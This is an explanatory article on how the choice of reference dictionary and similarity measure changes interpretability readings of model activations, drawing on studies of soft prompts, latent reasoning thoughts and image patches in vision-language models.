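# How the choice of reference dictionary changes the interpretation of a model's activations

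## What it means to read an activation against a reference

An activation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. The numbers aren't labelled, so researchers interpret an activation by comparing it with items whose meaning they already know, such as the vector for a word or the activations that a set of labelled photographs produces. The collection of known items is called the reference dictionary, or "reference" for short, and the description that results from the comparison is called a reading.

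Reading activations is part of interpretability, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Safety motivates much of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hope that knowledge of a model's internals will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour. For that purpose, a reading has to be about the model, but it also depends on the reference. Swapping the dictionary can change the words in the reading even when the model and the activation stay the same.

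### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. That row is the token's static embedding, and it is the same in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the word "chicken" as an example in *Speech and Language Processing*.

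The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward part, which works on each position by itself. A layer adds its result to the vector it received. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) writes this as

*h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ)

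where *h*ᵢ is the vector at one position before layer *i*, and *F*ᵢ is everything that layer computes. The running sum is the residual stream. The picture of layers that read from a shared stream and write back into it comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, and textbooks now teach it.

Because each layer only adds to the stream, the vector has the same number of entries at every layer (512 in the original transformer). We can therefore compare a vector from the middle of a model with a row of the embedding matrix, but the same numbers may not mean the same thing in both places.

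The additions also change what the vector represents. Jurafsky and Martin use a sentence about someone who walks along a pond and notices trees on the bank. At the input, "bank" has the same vector whether it means the edge of a pond or a financial institution. In later layers, attention has added information from "pond", and the activation at "bank" fits the water's edge much better. The activation for a token in a particular sentence at a particular layer is called a contextual embedding.

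After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final residual vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Some models reuse the embedding matrix for this step and others learn a second one, so "the model's own vocabulary" can mean two different sets of vectors.

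### The general recipe

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, wrote down a recipe that covers several methods which look different on the surface. It starts from a set of candidate descriptions. Each description has a vector *r* of the same size as the activation *h*. Then:

1. Score every candidate with a similarity function, *s* = *f*(*h*, *r*).
2. Keep the *k* candidates with the highest scores.
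3. Return their descriptions.

The activation enters only at step 1. The researcher decides the rest: which descriptions to include, where their vectors come from, how to measure similarity and how many answers to keep.

Two common methods compare an activation with vectors for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. EmbeddingLens ranks the rows of the embedding matrix by their cosine similarity to the activation. The logit lens multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, which ranks the tokens by inner product and shows what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. Krojer and colleagues see two limits in this approach. The result can only be a token, often a fragment of a word. Both methods also compare activations from every layer with the same fixed vectors, although it is unclear whether the input or output vectors are the natural comparison for the middle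 layers. The researchers instead use tokens inside whole sentences as the reference, which makes far more image patches readable in their experiments.

### Four kinds of reference

| Reference | What one entry is | What it can name | What it cannot name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tokens | A token's row in the embedding matrix, or its vector in the unembedding matrix | Any single token, word fragments included | Phrases, or which sense of "bank" |
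| Tokens in context | The activation of a token inside a particular sentence | A word as that sentence uses it | Anything the chosen sentences leave out |
| Curated concepts | A concept that people chose, tied to labelled examples or to a word | Whatever is on the list | Concepts nobody thought to list |
| Learned features | A direction that a second network found in the activations | Patterns with no ready-made word, once someone has described them | Patterns the second network missed |

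The vectors for static tokens already exist, and the researcher only has to run the model on some text to get vectors for tokens in context. Curated concepts take more work. A common approach is to collect activations from examples that show the concept and from examples that lack it, then fit a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The direction along which the classifier separates them becomes the concept's vector. People have to choose both the concept and the examples in each group.

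*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can start with human concepts and look for the parts of the network that match, or start with parts and ask what they do. Learned features belong to the second approach. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, provides such features. The dictionary is large because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts in its activations than the activations have dimensions. After training, a feature is a direction with an index number and no name. To name it, people or another language model look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and write down what those inputs seem to share.

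Labelling a feature therefore also depends on the probe dataset, the examples that researchers run through the model to label its parts. The same is true for individual neurons. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, asks how strongly a neuron responds to a "for" loop in computer code. The answer is a spread of values, one per prompt, because prompts differ in their variable names, their length and the text near the loop. The spread therefore depends on which prompts the researcher chose. Researchers who write templates by hand fix these other details without stating what they fixed. In passages of real code all of the details vary, and nobody can say which population of inputs the result describes.

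### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but an example with two is enough to show how much the similarity function and the dictionary matter. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary has two static tokens, bank = (2, 0) and river = (0, 1).

The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For "bank" it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, and for "river" it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the reading is "bank".

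Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. The activation and the entry for "river" have length 1, and the entry for "bank" has length 2. The score for "bank" therefore drops from 1.2 to 0.6 while "river" stays at 0.8, and the reading is "river". The activation's length is the same for every entry, so the inner product and cosine similarity disagree only because of the length of the entry for "bank".

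Which function to use depends on the question. The model's last step is a set of inner products, so a claim about what the model would predict calls for the inner product, including the effect of entry length. Cosine seems to suit a claim about which entry the activation resembles, but it can change even when the model's behavior does not. If a model uses its vectors only through inner products, one can double the first number in every activation and halve the first number in every dictionary entry without changing any output. The activation becomes (1.2, 0.8), "bank" becomes (1, 0) and "river" stays at (0, 1). The inner products are still 1.2 and 0.8, but the cosines are now about 0.83 for "bank" and 0.55 for "river", so the cosine reading changes from "river" to "bank".

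Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarities are not unique in some linear models, while in others regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, implicitly determines them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the training objective and the measure people apply afterwards. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the vectors can no longer be rescaled, and ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by distance. The paper accepts that the warning about cosine similarity holds for vectors a model learned through inner products. An unembedding matrix holds such vectors, so the warning plausibly applies to it too.

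Now we add an entry for "bank" as it appears in the sentence "the boat reached the bank", with the vector (0.7, 0.7). Its inner product with the original activation is 0.98 and its length is about 0.99, so its cosine is 0.99 and it ranks first by cosine. Plain "bank" still ranks first by inner product, at 1.2 to 0.98. The richer reading was available only because the dictionary included a sentence about a boat.

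If we remove the boat sentence from the dictionary, the method again returns "river", with a cosine of 0.8. If we also remove "river", it returns "bank", at 0.6. If we then replace the whole dictionary with violin = (−1, 0) and tax = (0, −1), the cosines are −0.6 and −0.8. The method still returns "violin" because it has the higher cosine, even though both entries point away from the activation.

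The recipe cannot return "none of these". A researcher can add a cut-off, but then has to justify it. With cosine, a poor match at least gets a low score. Softmax hides how poor the match is. On the inner products above, it gives "bank" 60% and "river" 40%, and with "river" removed, it gives "bank" 100%. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem because they can leave a feature at zero. But every feature has some strongest examples, so a person who labels it from those examples can still give it a label when none fits well.

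### Illusions, and four questions about a reading

An interpretability illusion is a reading that looks meaningful but does not match what the model represents or uses. The term goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a close variant, in which explanations look valid but do not reflect the model's computation. Forcing a choice among labels can easily produce such an illusion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* urges researchers to treat any description of a network's parts as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and says the field has too often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

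We can ask separately whether a reading is legible, whether it is stable when the reference changes, whether it beats a null control, and whether an intervention confirms it. A reading can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Barez and colleagues likewise score human interpretability, stability and causal validity separately, and they complain that many methods are never compared with a baseline such as random activations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards.

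A reading is legible if a person can see how its labels relate to the input. For a sentence about a boat, the label "river" is legible and "violin" is not. Legibility is the easiest property to check but the weakest evidence about the model, because it concerns the labels and the person reading them. Barez and colleagues warn that current habits reward explanations that persuade people over those that are faithful to the model.

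Assessing stability takes some judgement, because different dictionaries can name different things and some change is expected. In "the boat reached the bank", a change from "river" to "bank" makes the reading more precise and both labels fit the scene, whereas a change from "river" to "violin" is a contradiction. Wilam builds this kind of check into the method by drawing the whole set of prompts twice from the same declared distribution and using the disagreement between the two draws as the unit of noise. Agreement can still mislead, because two collections of captions that both focus on boats will agree about boats. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions in their reference may have influenced their judgements of what is readable.

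A similarity score means little until it is compared with a null control, which runs the same procedure where there is little to find, such as on random directions, shuffled data, or a network with random weights. In the toy example, the activation has a cosine of 0.99 with the nearest entry, an angle of about 8 degrees. The three entries point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, so a random direction would land that close to one of them nearly 14% of the time. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.99 with any one of them would be extremely unlikely. However, a real dictionary may have many thousands of entries, and each one is another chance for a match.

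*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a copy of the network with random weights as the basic null. Its title refers to a brain-scan analysis that found responses to emotional scenes in a dead salmon. The paper also lists other nulls, such as partly trained networks, and notes that each is used to answer a different question. Wilam requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of what null checks produce before anyone interprets it. One of these checks shuffles the labels on the prompts, and another compares two halves of the same group of prompts.

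An activation can hold information that later layers never use, perhaps left over from earlier processing, and a dictionary will still pick it up. To test whether the model uses a direction, a researcher changes the activation along it and observes the output. In the toy example, changing (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0) removes the component along "river". If the model was using that direction to represent a river, words about water should become less likely while unrelated text stays much the same. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction should not have the same effect.

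Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that arises from the intervention itself, when researchers change activations along arbitrary directions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that paper's definition of an illusion, arguing that it includes even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how the experimenters trained and evaluated their method. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when a researcher removes a direction the model was using, another pathway may take over and leave the output unchanged.

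## Soft prompts translated into their nearest words

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that researchers add to a language model's input to make it do a particular task. In an ordinary prompt, every vector is a row of the embedding matrix and stands for a token. The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, so they need not match any token.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes a simple way to make a soft prompt. The method freezes a trained model, turns the input text into a matrix of token embeddings, and puts a second matrix, the soft prompt, in front of it. Gradient descent then adjusts the second matrix to make the model give the right answers more probability. For a model with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers to train. At that size, prompts of 100 vectors scored as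 well on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as retraining every weight.

Soft prompt vectors enter the model where token embeddings normally go, so it seems natural to read each one as the token with the nearest static embedding. If static token embeddings are a good reference for any vectors, they should be a good reference for these.

Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the tokens nearest to each prompt vector. The five nearest were often closely related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors had no such groups around them, so they suggested that the prompts learn "word-like" representations. The neighbours were less closely related to the task than to each other. Prompts for a set of yes/no questions often had neighbours like "science" and "engineering", and about 20% of the questions were about nature or science. The neighbours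 made little sense when read as a sequence. Some of the resemblance to the task also came from the starting point of training. When training began at the embeddings of the task's answer labels, those labels often stayed among the nearest tokens. But the labels also appeared after random starts, so training must account for some of the resemblance.

### Prompts that resemble an unrelated text

In December 2021, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how much the nearest words tell us about what a soft prompt does. They chose a task and an unrelated text, then looked for a prompt that would solve the task while staying close to the text. Their training objective was to minimise

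ℓ′(*p*) = ℓ(*p*) + γ · ‖*p* − *E*(*t*)‖² / *L*

where *p* is the soft prompt, ℓ(*p*) is the usual loss on the task, *E*(*t*) holds the static embeddings of the target text *t*, and *L* is the number of tokens. The number γ sets how hard the text pulls. At zero this is ordinary prompt tuning, and the main experiments used 0.01.

The researchers used GPT-2, mostly the version with 774 million weights, and 62 target texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. To read a finished prompt, they replaced each vector with the token that had the highest inner product with it. They then scored the word overlap between these tokens and the target text, where 100 means a complete match.

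| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt near unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86 |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 1.4% of its original value. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, and its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated film reviews, and its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

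Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts to be close to correct descriptions of the task. Performance fell by about 1.6%, so prompts near the right words did no better than prompts near irrelevant ones.

On two-class film reviews, the loss in accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. The researchers attribute this to depth, since a deeper network can turn small differences at its input into more varied behaviour. But the larger GPT-2 models also have longer vectors, so the experiment doesn't isolate depth. The length of the target text also affected the overlap, which stayed below 60 for texts of only four tokens.

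### Why one text fits many prompts

A vocabulary is finite and the space of vectors is not, so some token has to stand for infinitely many vectors. Khashabi and colleagues prove a stronger claim, that this holds for every token. For one position in the prompt, the proof goes as follows:

1. Assign every vector to the token with the nearest embedding. This cuts the space into cells, one for each token.
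2. Pick a token with embedding *c*. Let *d* be the distance from *c* to the closest other embedding, and draw a ball of radius *d*/2 around *c*.
3. Any vector in the ball is less than *d*/2 from *c*. By the triangle inequality, it is more than *d* − *d*/2 = *d*/2 from every other embedding. The whole ball therefore lies inside the cell for *c*.
4. The ball contains infinitely many vectors, and all of them get the same token.

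Repeating this at each position gives infinitely many prompts for every text.

The proof works for nearest-neighbour projection under Euclidean distance and the other distances people normally use. The researchers state the result for any metric, meaning any distance that obeys rules such as the triangle inequality, which is slightly too broad. If a metric puts every pair of different vectors at distance 1, the ball in step 2 contains only *c*, and step 4 fails.

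The first proposition doesn't cover the inner product, which isn't a metric, although the experiments used it to read the prompts. With the inner product, a token may have no cell at all, because an entry halfway between two others scores the average of their scores and so can't exceed both. But if a token scores highest for some vector, it also scores highest for any positive multiple of that vector, so its cell again holds infinitely many vectors. The same argument works for cosine similarity. A second proposition extends the many-to-one claim to almost all projections, which matters less because nobody reads prompts with a projection picked at random.

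A reading becomes misleading when a model behaves differently for vectors in the same cell. The geometry alone doesn't make it misleading, since rounding temperatures to whole degrees also gives infinitely many values the same label and rarely does any harm. In the earlier toy dictionary, bank = (2, 0) and river = (0, 1), so the vectors (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) both read as "river" by distance, cosine and inner product. If a model answers "positive" when the first coordinate is above zero and "negative" otherwise, these two prompts produce opposite answers.

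The experiments provide evidence that real models do this. Khashabi and colleagues used each of the 62 texts for all five tasks, so nearly the same words stood for both a film-review classifier and a news classifier.

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models that generate, detect and classify images. They trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, starting from the embeddings of various words. One trained embedding is closest to the word "cat" but makes the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Embeddings near words unrelated to the concept worked about as well as those near related words.

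### Soft prompts that nobody disguised

These results show that a static-token reading doesn't determine what a prompt does, but not that every such reading is wrong. Khashabi and colleagues started each prompt at the target text and, in the disguised cases, penalised it for moving away. So they showed that misleading prompts exist close to almost any text of reasonable length, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

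An arithmetic experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) is closer to the ordinary case. The researchers trained four soft prompts, each with ten vectors, to make a small model add or multiply one- or two-digit numbers. The training did not push the prompts towards any text. With these prompts, the model answered correctly 86% to 100% of the time. The nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, at a cosine of about 0.8. Despite the high cosine, the addition and multiplication prompts therefore had identical translations.

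In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that soft prompts are word-like. They found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warn that comparing the two directly may mislead. This can be true even if Lester and colleagues described the neighbours correctly, because a nearest-neighbour search returns the closest words however far away they are. A vector's five nearest words can be related to each other even when the vector is far from every word.

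A more direct test is to replace the soft prompt with its nearest tokens and see whether the model performs as well. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), the nearest tokens were gibberish and the whole performance gain disappeared. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports partial success with soft prompts for finding objects in images. On six datasets the nearest tokens kept about 33% of the gain, and on two others they did worse than no soft prompt at all. Across all eight, they kept about 24%, although the main text describes the retained share as "most of the adaptation". The baseline prompt had no extra tokens, so we can't tell how much of the gain random tokens would have kept.

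### The same prompts against other references

The object-detection experiments also compared soft prompts with a second dictionary of vectors for small image patches. In one setup, the researchers left the object's name out of the question, so the soft prompt had to supply it. The nearest text tokens stayed close to the space character where training had started, but the nearest image patches showed the object. Someone with only the text dictionary would have concluded that the prompt contained almost nothing.

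When the question named the object, the nearest patches no longer showed it. The researchers think these prompts act as general instructions for the task. Replacing the prompts' vectors with the nearest patches worked worse than replacing them with text tokens, and on three datasets the model stopped producing usable detections.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's blog post, uses sparse autoencoder features as the reference. The researcher trained a soft prompt to imitate the instruction "Be concise." Its nearest tokens, which included "London" and a Korean word for "became", all had cosine similarities of only about 0.09. The written instruction activated 532 features in a middle layer. The soft prompt activated only 5 of these, mostly features that detect noise and anomalies. The researcher then trained another soft prompt inside sentence frames such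 as "Be ___." This one shared 36 features with the instruction, including some for brevity, and when asked what the soft prompt meant, the model replied "Be concise."

Both prompts imitated the instruction, closing 97% and 99% of the gap in the model's output. Their interpretations therefore differed even though they had nearly the same effect, as also happened when Khashabi and colleagues pulled prompts for one task towards different texts. The features may also have been a poor reference for the first prompt. The autoencoder's error in reconstructing that prompt's activations was about 50 times as large as for random tokens, which suggests that the activations lay well outside the range the dictionary was built to describe.

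Other methods describe the whole prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) points out that looking up one token at a time assumes each vector has its own meaning. Its method, InSPEcT, inserts the prompt's activations into a second run of the model, which writes a description of the task. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, instead trained a copy of the model on pairs of soft prompts and written task descriptions. On new tasks, prompting with the copy's translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT.

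A quarter of the translations did at least as well as the true task description. Much of the loss therefore comes from replacing a soft prompt with text at all, and the low figure doesn't mean that most of the translations were wrong. But a fluent translation can still be badly wrong. One prompt for rating film reviews was translated as an instruction to sort invitations from requests for retweets.

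### Latent thoughts

Some models also produce vectors instead of words while they work on a problem. A reasoning model normally writes its intermediate steps as text, but a latent reasoning model feeds the final-layer activation at one position back in as the input at the next, without converting it to a token. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts, or continuous thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, read the thoughts of two such designs, Coconut and CODI, through the unembedding matrix. They searched the ten highest-ranked tokens for each thought for a complete correct solution to an arithmetic problem. When the search could also use numbers from the question, they found one in 65% to 93% of the problems the model answered correctly, depending on the model. As a control, they looked for solutions to other problems with the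 same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time.

They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the top number in the matching thought changed as expected. For 67% of the most readable model's correct answers, they could assemble a solution in which every step passed all three checks.

Vocabulary tokens thus work much better here than they did for soft prompts, probably because each thought is a final-layer activation, which the unembedding matrix normally turns into words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that both designs learn from written solutions, which may make their thoughts unusually readable. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses that connection by comparing latent thoughts with the model's representations of written reasoning.

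However, a readable thought may contribute little to the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a control model that has fixed, learned vectors in place of thoughts and feeds nothing back. On arithmetic, the control's vectors matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. But removing these vectors lowered the control's accuracy only from 26.4% to 21.4%, while removing CODI's thoughts lowered its accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%.

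On a task that involves following links in a graph, earlier researchers had interpreted Coconut's thoughts as a search that considers several paths and gradually settles on one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the control. When they removed Coconut's thoughts, its accuracy on the task fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

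## Image patches inside a language model

A language model that answers questions about photographs usually converts each patch, a small square of the picture, into a vector and puts these vectors in its input alongside the words. The vectors need not match any token. Krojer and colleagues measured how often such a vector has a description that fits the picture. Across 15 models, the average was 24% when they compared the vectors with the unembedding matrix, 32% with the input embeddings and 68% with vectors for words inside sentences.

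### From pixels to vectors

A vision-language model of this kind has three parts. The vision encoder, a network already trained on images, divides the picture into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. The language model then processes them layer by layer, as it does token embeddings.

Krojer and colleagues built nine such models by combining three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B). They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, using pictures with long captions. The training objective was to increase the probability that the language model gave to the correct caption. This objective does not reward the projector for placing a patch near any word's vector. DINOv2 had also learned from images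 alone.

The models still wrote reasonable captions. An automated grader gave them 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL, an off-the-shelf model with much more training. A language model trained only on text can therefore use the output of a small projector. One possible reason is that the projector maps patches close to vectors the model already computes for words, but testing this requires choosing which word vectors to compare them with.

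### A reference made of captions

The researchers' method, LatentLens, uses the activations of words in sentences. It works in four steps:

1. Run 2.99 million short captions through the language model. They come from Visual Genome, a collection in which people described parts of photographs, such as "the door of a pickup truck".
2. Store token activations at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save memory, keep at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer.
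3. Take a patch's activation at any layer and compute its cosine similarity with all the stored vectors, whichever layer they come from.
4. Return the five nearest tokens, with the captions that contain them.

For each model, layer and method, the researchers tested 100 patches with GPT-5 as the judge. The judge received the top five words and the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. If at least one word fitted, the patch counted as interpretable. For LatentLens, the judge saw only the matched words and not the captions, because whole captions sometimes led it to find connections that weren't there.

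The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves. The judge's labels matched their majority verdict in 84.4% of these cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68.

### How the results differ between models

With LatentLens, between 60% and 85% of patches were interpretable at every layer in almost all nine models, although the rate fell to about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo models. Rates varied more with the other references. With input embeddings, the rate was 34% to 62% for models built on OLMo, 20% to 50% for those built on Llama 3 and under 20% for those built on Qwen2. With the logit lens, it was below 25% in the early layers of every model and rose to between 60% and 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. A researcher who tried only input embeddings would therefore have reached different conclusions about whether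 patches resemble language, depending on whether the model was built on Qwen2 or OLMo.

The logit lens often works badly in early layers, so the researchers also tried the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer. They tested it on the three models with the lowest logit-lens scores and the one with the highest.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
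|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens correction helped one model slightly and hurt the other three. The lens learns to predict the model's final output at the same position, but caption training scores the output only at the caption's tokens. That training doesn't push the model to produce a sensible next word at an image patch, so a better prediction of the output there doesn't necessarily describe the patch any better.

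The share of patches that LatentLens found interpretable varied more across six off-the-shelf models: 86% in Molmo-7B-D, 78% in Molmo-72B, 55% to 62% in Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 33% to 35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. LatentLens still had the highest average of the three methods on every model, though the input embeddings came close on Molmo-72B, at 70%.

### A church tower and a couch

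One of the paper's examples is an image patch on a church tower. LatentLens returns close descriptions at every layer, such as "large tower with clocks", where "clocks" is the matched word. The logit lens returns a few fitting tokens at a late layer, but at other layers it often returns word fragments, punctuation or unrelated text in other languages.

In another picture, one patch shows the printed word "couch". LatentLens returns "couch" for this patch, and the logit lens returns "potato". Both readings are reasonable. The logit lens predicts the next token, and "potato" is a good guess after "couch". The caption reference contains the activations of words that the model has just read, so it returns the word itself. A low score for the logit lens may therefore mean only that the judge was scoring something other than next-token prediction.

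The surrounding caption can add detail. In a sample of 50 patches that the judge had already accepted, the researchers found that the words before the match improved the description for 64%, made no difference for 28% and misled for 8%. But only one token's activation has to resemble the patch, so the rest of the caption may not describe it. For example, one patch matched the word "behind" in a long caption about friends in matching aprons posing in front of a blue car.

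### How generous is the 68%?

The judge's instructions allowed three kinds of match. A concrete match names something visible in the marked region, a global match names something elsewhere in the picture, and an abstract match names a related idea. The abstract category was broad and included "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context".

Between 65% and 75% of the accepted descriptions were concrete. If the same proportions hold for patches, counting only concrete matches would lower the overall rate from 68% to between 44% and 51%. Even the concrete matches were often words that fit many photographs, most commonly "black", "white", "gray" and "brown". The most common abstract matches, "foreground" and "background", also fit many photographs.

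The rule that one good word in five is enough also raises the rate. Suppose a word drawn at random from the captions has a 10% chance of fitting a given patch. The chance that at least one of five such words fits is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. At 5% per word it is still about 23%. (The five nearest words are often related to each other, which would bring these figures down.)

The same judge scored all three methods, so lenient rules can't by themselves explain why LatentLens did better. Differences in the word lists may explain part of it. LatentLens can only return words that somebody used to describe a photograph, while the other methods search the whole vocabulary, which includes pieces of computer code such as ".urlencoded". Krojer and colleagues also used the captions to complete LatentLens's word fragments before showing them to the judge, so that "b", "elf" and "ry" became "belfry". They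 couldn't do this for tokens from the embedding matrix, which have no captions. Searching only the input embeddings of words that occur in the captions would show how much of LatentLens's advantage comes from the word list and how much from the context.

The researchers did vary the size of the reference. They sampled the stored vectors at random and measured the average rate on three models:

| Share of the stored vectors | Interpretable patches |
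|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

The researchers conclude that a smaller reference makes descriptions less precise but rarely makes a patch uninterpretable. That may be right, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern, because even a small sample of photo captions is likely to contain colours and words like "background". All the samples also came from the same set of captions, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a different kind of text would perform. They expect worse results for scientific images and for non-Western settings, which Visual Genome covers poorly.

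In a further experiment with 20 patches, another language model rewrote the best captions over six rounds, keeping the versions closest to the patch. Cosine similarity rose in 17 of the 20 cases, by an average of 0.017. In seven cases, a word that had ranked lower in the original reference moved to first place. For one patch, the nearest match changed from "beef" in a caption about a sign to "meats" in a caption about a placard. These two readings mean nearly the same thing.

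### Two experiments that come close to a null control

The paper reports no null control of the usual kind, such as running LatentLens on random vectors or showing the judge the words for one picture next to a different picture. The second test would take little effort and be especially useful, because it would keep the mix of words the same and measure how often that mix fits by chance.

Two of their experiments serve as partial substitutes. In the first, they measured the OLMo and CLIP model during training. After 100 of the 12,000 steps, the judge accepted 11.7% of patches, which the researchers call near-random. This suggests that accidental matches are much rarer than the 41% in the calculation above. However, a barely trained projector may send most patches to the same few irrelevant words, which would rarely fit anything, so the 11.7% might not apply to a trained model, whose neighbours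 are mostly colours and objects.

In the second experiment, the projector was trained to help the model say whether an object was at the "top" or "bottom" of a picture, instead of writing captions. The judge still accepted about 38% of patches, compared with 72% for the captioning model. The accepted words were a small generic set, including "upper", "background" and "outside", and none of the top five were among the captioning model's top five.

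Some of these matches may be genuine, since a model that has to locate objects could well represent "upper". But a model can evidently reach 38% under these rules even when its patches contain so little detail that can be named. The 34 percentage points by which the captioning model exceeds this are therefore better evidence that patches resemble specific words than its full 72%.

The same experiments tested stability. With a different random seed, the overall rate barely changed, but on average only 2.5 of the top five tokens stayed the same. The researchers say the new tokens were still very similar in meaning. Replacing the three-layer projector with a single linear map also left the rate almost unchanged, which suggests the match between images and text doesn't depend on a powerful projector.

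### When cosine similarity misleads

Cosine similarity can be misleading for any reference made of activations, because unrelated activations can have high similarity. Unlike random vectors, they can share a large common component and lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. A few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, called rogue dimensions, cause a similar problem because they can determine the cosine almost alone.

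A small example shows how this can change a reading. Suppose every vector has a 3 in its first coordinate, and the other two coordinates carry the meaning:

| | Vector | Cosine with the patch | After subtracting (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | (3, 1, 0) | | |
| "clock" | (3, 3, 0) | 0.89 | 1 |
| "sofa" | (3, 0, 0.5) | 0.94 | 0 |

The patch and "clock" have the same meaning, since both differ from the common vector in the same direction. "Sofa" still ranks first because it lies closer to the common vector and so has a high cosine with everything. Subtracting the common vector, which researchers call centring, puts "clock" first.

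Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, centre their vectors for this reason. They subtract the average vector of 100 varied words from each word's vector, and the average patch vector of a plain grey picture from each patch's vector. LatentLens compares the activations without centring them.

Krojer and colleagues looked for rogue dimensions. For each model, they took the patch activation with the greatest length and plotted its coordinates. The values followed a bell curve, so the length came from all the coordinates and not from a few. This makes it unlikely that rogue dimensions in the patches drive the results. However, the plots leave out the caption vectors and would not reveal a common component spread evenly over many coordinates.

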